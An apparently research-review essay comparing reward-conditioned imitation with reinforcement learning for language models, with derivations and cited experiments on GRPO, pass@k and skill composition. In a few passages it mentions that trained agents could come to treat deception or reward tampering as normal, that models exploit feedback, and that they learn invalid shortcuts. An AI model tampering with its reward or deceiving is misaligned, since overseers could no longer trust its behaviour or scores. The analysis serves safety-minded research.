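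In a test of folding T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts per round without human corrections. After two rounds they completed about 50% more items per hour. When they assembled cardboard boxes, the number completed per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice its starting level after the second. In another test, the robots had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position from which the original model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, they succeeded 97% of the time.

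In each round, the data for box assembly included 360 attempts during which a person could take over. The program always labelled the person's corrections as positive. These corrections can add actions to the data that the model would never have taken on its own.

Amin and colleagues also used a version of PPO to train a model on the same folding data, and that model completed far fewer items per hour. PPO normally learns from samples that the current model has just produced, but here it had to use data from earlier models. The comparison therefore shows that conditioning makes good use of old data, but not how well PPO would have done with its own attempts. The researchers compared the robots with earlier versions of the model, so it is also unclear whether they beat the best human demonstrations.

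### Reward tokens inside reinforcement learning

Zhong and colleagues used reward tokens to solve a problem with GRPO, which subtracts a group's average reward from each response's reward. If every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, the subtraction leaves zero for every response and the model learns nothing from the group. If a model succeeds 95% of the time, all the attempts in a group of eight will succeed about two-thirds of the time.

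Their method, RC-GRPO, puts a high-reward token in the input for some attempts and a low-reward token for the rest, so that groups contain both successes and failures. Before this stage, the model trains on a mixture of successful and failed attempts labelled with these tokens. They tested the method on tasks that require a series of calls to software tools:

| First stage | Second stage | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
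|---|---|---|---|
| Successful examples only | GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Successful examples only | RC-GRPO | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Reward-conditioned | GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Reward-conditioned | RC-GRPO | 85.00% | 48.75% |

The tokens did not help when the model had never learned what they meant, but after reward-conditioned training they added 11.25 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. The accuracies are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests about 80 test tasks, so Llama's gain is probably two tasks. The choice of first-stage training mattered more than the tokens in the second stage. When the second stage was ordinary GRPO, reward-conditioned training beat training on successes alone by 25 points for Qwen and about 11 for Llama.

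RC-GRPO treats labels differently from iterated conditioning methods such as Quark. When the model succeeds with the low-reward token in its input, RC-GRPO makes that response more probable under the same token, which gradually weakens the token's association with low reward. Quark would instead put the response in a high-reward group and train on it with a high-reward token.

### Where the improvement comes from

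Tomek Korbak, who led the study of reward-conditioned pretraining, objected to Marks's proposal to train a Decision Transformer on its own attempts. Korbak argued that the reward and the consequences of each action have to come from outside the model. If the model also generated these and then trained on the resulting episodes, its parameters should not change on average. Marks agreed and clarified that the environment supplies both in the proposal.

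The reason is a short calculation. When a model samples from its own distribution and trains on the samples, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Training on a sample raises its probability and lowers that of the others, and these changes cancel on average. For example, suppose a single parameter controls the probability that the model gives D, which is currently 10%. Under the usual parameterisation, training on a D moves the parameter up by 0.9 units, and training on anything else moves it down by 0.1. The average movement is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.

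Chance can still change the model in any particular run. If a response has a probability of one in a thousand, a model that exactly reproduces 100 of its own samples will usually lose that response, and occasionally make it ten times as common. Over many rounds, the model tends to lose variety without getting better.

An outside score stops the changes from cancelling. Suppose the model samples with the high token in its input, and g(y) is the chance that the scorer then gives response y the high label. Only the responses that earn the label train the model under the high token, so the average gradient for that token is

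$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\mathrm{high})}\left[g(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\mathrm{high})\right]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\mathrm{high})}\left[g(y)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the policy gradient for a reward of 1 when a response receives the high label and 0 otherwise, so it points in the direction that most increases the chance of receiving that label. If every response is equally likely to receive it, the gradient is again zero. For the same reason, GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses with identical rewards.

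So the improvement needs an outside score that distinguishes between responses, and responses that differ enough for the score to separate them. The experiments support both requirements. Quark did much worse when its samples came from the original model, although the scorer was the same. Abadal Lloret and colleagues tested the first requirement by having GPT-3.5 write unrestricted critiques of summaries. The critiques sometimes contradicted each other about the same summary, and after six rounds the average reward-model score was 2.82, no better than the 2.89 at the start.

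### Imitation or reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about what to call this process. Marks presents it as a form of generative modelling, which might keep some of the safety advantages of imitation. Zheng and colleagues call their method a reinforcement learning algorithm, but stress that it learns to predict sequences of actions and never explicitly maximises the return. Lu and colleagues describe Quark as reinforcement learning, and Amin and colleagues describe their robot training the same way. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* includes both of the methods that learn from written feedback, but its definition also covers a model that merely revises an answer after criticism.

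The method can be called imitation because every update uses a loss that trains the model to reproduce an existing response under the label that response earned. Poor responses remain probable under low labels. The loss also puts less pressure on the model to exploit the exact way the scorer assigns scores. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues' model matched GRPO's accuracy with lower reward-model scores. But the length collapse shows that a model trained with this loss can still exploit feedback.

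The argument for calling this method reinforcement learning is that the model produces responses, an outside source evaluates them, and the evaluation changes what the model produces next. Luo and colleagues argue that this interaction is the essence of reinforcement learning, whatever form the feedback takes. They note that the gradient of their loss, when applied to the model's own samples, is a policy gradient that gives every sample the same weight. The label determines which request each sample affects.

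I find the second case stronger on whether a model can exceed its data. The gradient calculation shows that the first update after sampling, under the high token, is a policy gradient update. Later updates on the same batch differ, because the model moves towards matching the whole batch instead of continuing to raise its expected reward. Despite this difference, neither algorithm is limited by the best response in the original dataset. In later rounds of iterated conditioning, the model mostly imitates its own best attempts.

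This also weakens the safety argument for imitation. Marks warned that an agent trained this way for long enough could come to treat deception or tampering with its reward as normal, high-scoring behaviour. Marks suggested, among other things, keeping a fixed share of human data in the training set, such as half. In the running example, D still takes over when half of every pool comes from the original data policy, but in the seventh round instead of the fifth. This is because the high label selects only from the top fifth of the pool, where the human data make up a shrinking share. Limiting the number of rounds gives a firmer guarantee, because k rounds of conditioning on the top fifth can make any response at most 5^k times as probable as under the data policy.

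## What reinforcement learning adds

A policy gradient can use any reward, not just success at earning a high label. The model writes a response y to a prompt x, a reward source scores it, and training changes the parameters θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

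The baseline b is usually the average reward for the prompt. Subtracting it makes individual updates less noisy and leaves the average update unchanged, because training on unscored samples from the model itself has no effect on average. The formula uses only the score, as *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) explains. A program that returns "pass" or "fail" can therefore supply the reward.

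A conditioning update is ∇ log π(y | x, r), where the reward is part of the input rather than a multiplier on the gradient.

Suppose a model gives four answers to a maths problem and one is correct. GRPO subtracts the average reward of 0.25 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.43:

| Answer | Reward | Weight in the GRPO update | Weight in the conditioning update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 1 | +1.73 | +1, with "correct" in the input |
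| Each wrong answer | 0 | −0.58 | +1, with "incorrect" in the input |

GRPO makes each wrong answer less probable. A reward-conditioned model is instead trained to produce wrong answers only when given the label "incorrect", so it mainly learns from them what that label means.

The policy gradient formula also requires samples from the current model, whereas conditioning can use responses from any source. Training a conditioned model is complete once the model matches the labelled data, which in the running example means giving B 75% of the time under the top-fifth label. Policy gradient training without a KL penalty continues until the average reward is as high as possible, which here means always giving D.

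Reinforcement learning may take a long time to get there. If each response in the example has its own adjustable parameter, the average update to that parameter is the response's probability times its advantage, which is −0.095 for A, 0.066 for B, 0.028 for C and 0.0007 for D. The first updates therefore mostly replace A with B, and D becomes rarer relative to B. By contrast, one ideal round of conditioning on the top fifth makes D five times as common.

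### Learning from failed attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained two models on maths problems by only penalising wrong answers. Pass@k improved for every k up to 256, and often matched or beat that of models trained with PPO and GRPO. Reinforcing only the right answers improved pass@1 but lowered pass@k for larger k. One likely reason is that reinforcing one right answer makes other right answers less probable, while penalising a wrong answer shifts its probability to all the other answers.

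In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) looked at failures in a task where a program can check every step. They pretrained a small transformer to rewrite strings one rule at a time, for example by replacing "dff" with "b". They then trained it to reduce a long string to a single target symbol, with a reward of 1 for ending on that symbol. Some strings needed too many steps to fit within the 256-token limit, so the model had to find shortcuts that merged several steps into one. The reward did not depend on whether the shortcuts were valid.

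Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts and discards the others, which is close to iterated conditioning with "correct" as the only label. In one comparison with GRPO, rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then levelled off while GRPO continued to improve. Rejection fine-tuning also produced many more invalid shortcuts.

Their explanation compares how often a shortcut appears in successes and in failures. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and the shortcut appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. The GRPO update for that shortcut is proportional to

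$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/2 − 5/6, which is negative, so GRPO makes the shortcut less common. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the shortcut, because half of the successful attempts contain it.

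An ideal model conditioned on "correct" would copy it too. Its training data include the failures under a different label, but plain conditioning does not compare the two. Guidance that contrasts the high label with the low one would, although Abdulsalam and colleagues did not test reward tokens.

### Fresh samples or a different loss

Comparisons between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning usually change the loss, the feedback and the data all at once, as *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, kept the loss fixed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they refreshed the copy of the model that generated the responses:

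| Training | Copy refreshed | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9% | – |
| DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Fresh samples added about 5 points on maths and 30 on AlpacaEval. Replacing DPO with GRPO made almost no difference on maths and lowered the AlpacaEval score. Samples from a copy of the model up to 100 updates old worked as well on maths as completely fresh ones.

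Wang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, offer a theory of training on slightly old samples. They study a version of REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, that makes S updates before drawing new samples. During those updates the model moves towards a fixed target, the distribution of its earlier samples weighted by their rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1, this target is the earlier model's distribution conditioned on success. So with S = 1 the method is an ordinary policy gradient, and with a large S it is close to repeated conditioning on "correct". This version doesn't penalize failed attempts, because a reward of 0 gives them no weight.

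Training on old samples can give worse results. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) used the ordinary next-token loss on answers that were correct and short. Resampling throughout training worked better than applying the same filter to seven large batches, each with enough samples for 50 training steps. The paper attributes the success of reinforcement learning on this task to fresh data rather than a sophisticated objective.

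*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* trained small models to match a stronger teacher's token probabilities. Whether the training text was freshly sampled mattered little when the loss was the forward KL divergence, which conditioning also minimises, and considerably more when it was the reverse KL divergence. But a teacher can supply the right probabilities for any text, whereas a model trained on reward labels learns about a good response only if someone samples it. This may be why Quark depended so heavily on samples from the improving model.

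It is less obvious why fresh samples help when a reward model trained on the old data scores them, since they add no new human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, using models that summarise Reddit posts. In one version, they ran DPO directly on human comparisons. In the other, online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the language model write 25 summaries per post, and ran DPO on the summaries that the reward model ranked best and worst. Both versions used the same settings and number of updates, but GPT-4o preferred the online version's summaries.

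Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two routes lead to the same policy if the reward model and language model can represent the same set of functions and training finds the exact optimum. They think the routes differ in practice because judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to judge from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are best according to a simple judge. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked summaries about as well as one of equal size. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that the extra samples just make optimisation easier.

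If this explanation is right, conditioning can have the same advantage. One-round conditioning has to learn to write good responses directly from the labelled data, but iterated conditioning can also use a reward model to score new responses.

### Surpassing the annotators

Meta's *Llama 2* paper (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) made an early claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback enables language models to surpass human annotators on certain tasks. Annotators vary in how well they write, and a model trained to imitate them learns from their worst answers as well as their best. A reward model soon learns to score the worst answers low. People can also judge which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either.

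This interpretation did not come from a controlled test. It concerns the second threshold, the best recorded response to the same prompt, and would apply to any method that scores new responses. In Abadal Lloret and colleagues' summarisation experiments, both PPO and iterated conditioning exceeded the average score of the human references.

### Base models with many attempts

When answers can be checked, researchers can run a harder test and see whether a trained model solves any problems that the base model it started from could not. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the maths benchmark Minerva,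 a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the success rate to 80% on one problem and lowers it to 0.1% on the other, pass@1 rises to 40% but pass@256 falls to 61%. Yue and colleagues found that pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems during training, while pass@256 fell steadily.

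The base models could solve hard problems through sound reasoning, not just lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school maths problems that each model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

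They also found that the base model gave the trained model's answers a relatively high probability per token, and took this as evidence that the base model already contained the same reasoning. This evidence is weaker because the test used only two problems, and a wrong answer in a familiar style can have as high a probability per token as a right one.

Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Even with the best one, pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 on held-out problems similar to the training set. An ideal model conditioned on "correct" would have no such gap, so reinforcement learning was still far below the limit that the imitation argument sets for conditioning. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every k.

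### Gains hidden by losses

A model may have learned to solve new problems even if its pass@256 fell. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that some problems Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number that had been solvable no longer were. Chance accounts for some of this movement, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will fail all 256 about three-quarters of the time.

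The researchers attribute the losses to updating the model on problems it can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the true success rate is probably high enough that pass@256 is already close to 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 much, but it can concentrate probability on fewer kinds of solution. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks.

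Those updates included no correct answers and could only make the sampled wrong answers less probable. Standard GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, so the researchers used a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average. A reward-conditioned model trained on the same data would learn only how to answer when conditioned on "incorrect". The policy gradient therefore has an advantage over plain conditioning here that does not come from fresh samples.

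The full method gives the most weight to problems the model has not yet solved. At 256 attempts per problem, it matched or slightly exceeded the base model on three benchmarks and raised the AIME 2025 score from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. Ordinary REINFORCE lowered the AIME score from 53.3% to 50.0%. The full method's pass@1 was slightly lower than GRPO's on all four benchmarks.

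Longer training is another proposed remedy. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that longer reinforcement learning can solve problems that the base model fails even when sampled many times. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and later widens it. But more passes over the same problems may not be enough. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues extended training from 5 to 20 epochs, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

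A few worked solutions from a stronger model may help more. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 attempts per problem to find problems near the edge of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems before applying GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions are new data, so not all of the gain can be attributed to reinforcement learning.

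### New combinations of skills

Reinforcement learning changes behaviour only in states that the current model already reaches, as *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) observes. But training on easier problems can lead the model towards solutions that it would almost never have sampled at first.

Suppose a hard problem needs four shortcuts, and the model gets each one right once in a thousand attempts. It would solve the problem once in a trillion attempts. But it would solve a problem that needs only one shortcut once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If training on these easier problems raises the success rate for each shortcut to 50%, the model will solve the hard problem one time in 16. It will then have passed the fourth threshold under the looser definition of support. Iterated conditioning could in principle do the same, because it also learns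 from successes on the easier problems.

The string-rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues comes close to this example. The base model solved none of the 32 test problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per problem, so its average success rate on them was below about one in 10,000, with 95% confidence. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. The shortcuts appeared late in training, and the model increasingly reused those it had already found.

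The model later developed far more shortcuts when its pretraining data contained long chains of reducing steps than when the same steps were equally common but more scattered.

They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, after a first stage that demonstrated only single steps. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit. Before GRPO, it rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a shortcut that its training had never required, and applied it correctly to seven of nine circuits.

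Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied the combination of skills more directly. They taught a model a set of made-up functions that transform strings, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model could then solve combinations it had not seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the individual steps. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

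Other experiments found transfer to harder combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked maths problems reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training improved performance on larger puzzles and on forms of arithmetic expression that were not in the training data.

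But *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two maths skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy. The difference may be that *OMEGA* trained each skill in isolation, while Yuan and colleagues rewarded combinations of skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills, but that training on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

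In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if the earlier supervised training had included some chains of two. Otherwise the model did not improve, even though it had the individual skills and was rewarded for combining them. There may have been too few successful chains for it to learn from.

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different kind of evidence to argue that training mostly amplifies existing reasoning. It found that model weights and outputs change almost linearly during reinforcement learning, which it interprets as strengthening patterns established early in training. But linear change does not rule out new behaviour. In the example with four shortcuts, a steady rise in each shortcut's success rate would produce a sudden rise in the number of hard problems solved.

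### How much reward a given distance can buy

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact limit. Its ideal policy π* satisfies log(π*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z. Averaging both sides over the ideal policy's responses, then over the reference model's, and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]=\beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\right]$$

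Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that no other policy with the same KL divergence from the reference model can earn a higher average reward. They also show how to estimate this limit from the reference model's samples before any training, although an estimate from a small sample would miss the value of a response as rare as D.

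The running example shows how near different methods come to the limit. The distance here is KL(π ‖ π_ref):

| Method | Distance from the data policy | Average reward | Highest possible at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal conditioning on the top fifth | 1.23 | 0.676 | 0.725 |
| Best of 16 samples | 1.58 | 0.768 | 0.776 |
| Ideal KL-penalised policy, β = 0.1 | 2.13 | 0.840 | 0.840 |

Conditioning on the top fifth falls short of the possible gain because some Bs get the same label as C and D. Best-of-n always selects the sampled response with the highest reward, and achieves almost all of the gain.

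Monteiro Paes and colleagues found the same on real tasks when they measured reward against distance from the original model for safe responses and for summaries. Best-of-n closely followed the theoretical limit, while the reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it, changing the model more than they needed to for the reward they gained. With an imperfect reward model, a weaker KL penalty also widens the gap between the true quality achieved and what a perfect reward model would have allowed.

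Best-of-n is efficient, but it takes a lot of computation. Its distance from the reference model is at most log n, so reaching a distance of 10 takes at least 22,000 samples for every response. A trained model could be that far from the reference model and need only one sample. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that best-of-n and ideal KL-constrained reinforcement learning become nearly the same per token as responses get longer. The proof assumes that each token depends only on a limited stretch of earlier text and that the reward is a sum of local scores. But n has to grow exponentially with response length, so a distance of only 0.05 per token over 1,000 tokens would require about 5 × 10²¹ samples.

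The limit applies to a given distance and does not restrict how far training can go. Making a one-in-a-trillion response nearly certain requires a distance of about 28 on that prompt. Best-of-1,024 sampling reaches at most 6.9, so training can solve problems that this sampling misses.

### Proofs of open problems

No training text contains a solution to an open mathematical problem, so an AI system that solves one has done better than every recorded response to it. A machine-checked proof also leaves little room for the kind of error a reward model makes.

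But a proof alone does not show that reinforcement learning was necessary. A pretrained model might produce such a proof very rarely, and a system could find it by sampling the model enough times and checking each attempt.

To measure what reinforcement learning contributed, a company would have to give the same problem to the same model before and after that training, with equal numbers of agents and the same proof checker. Without such a comparison, readers cannot tell from a public account of a proof how much reinforcement learning contributed. The string and circuit experiments compare a model before and after training, but on much easier problems.
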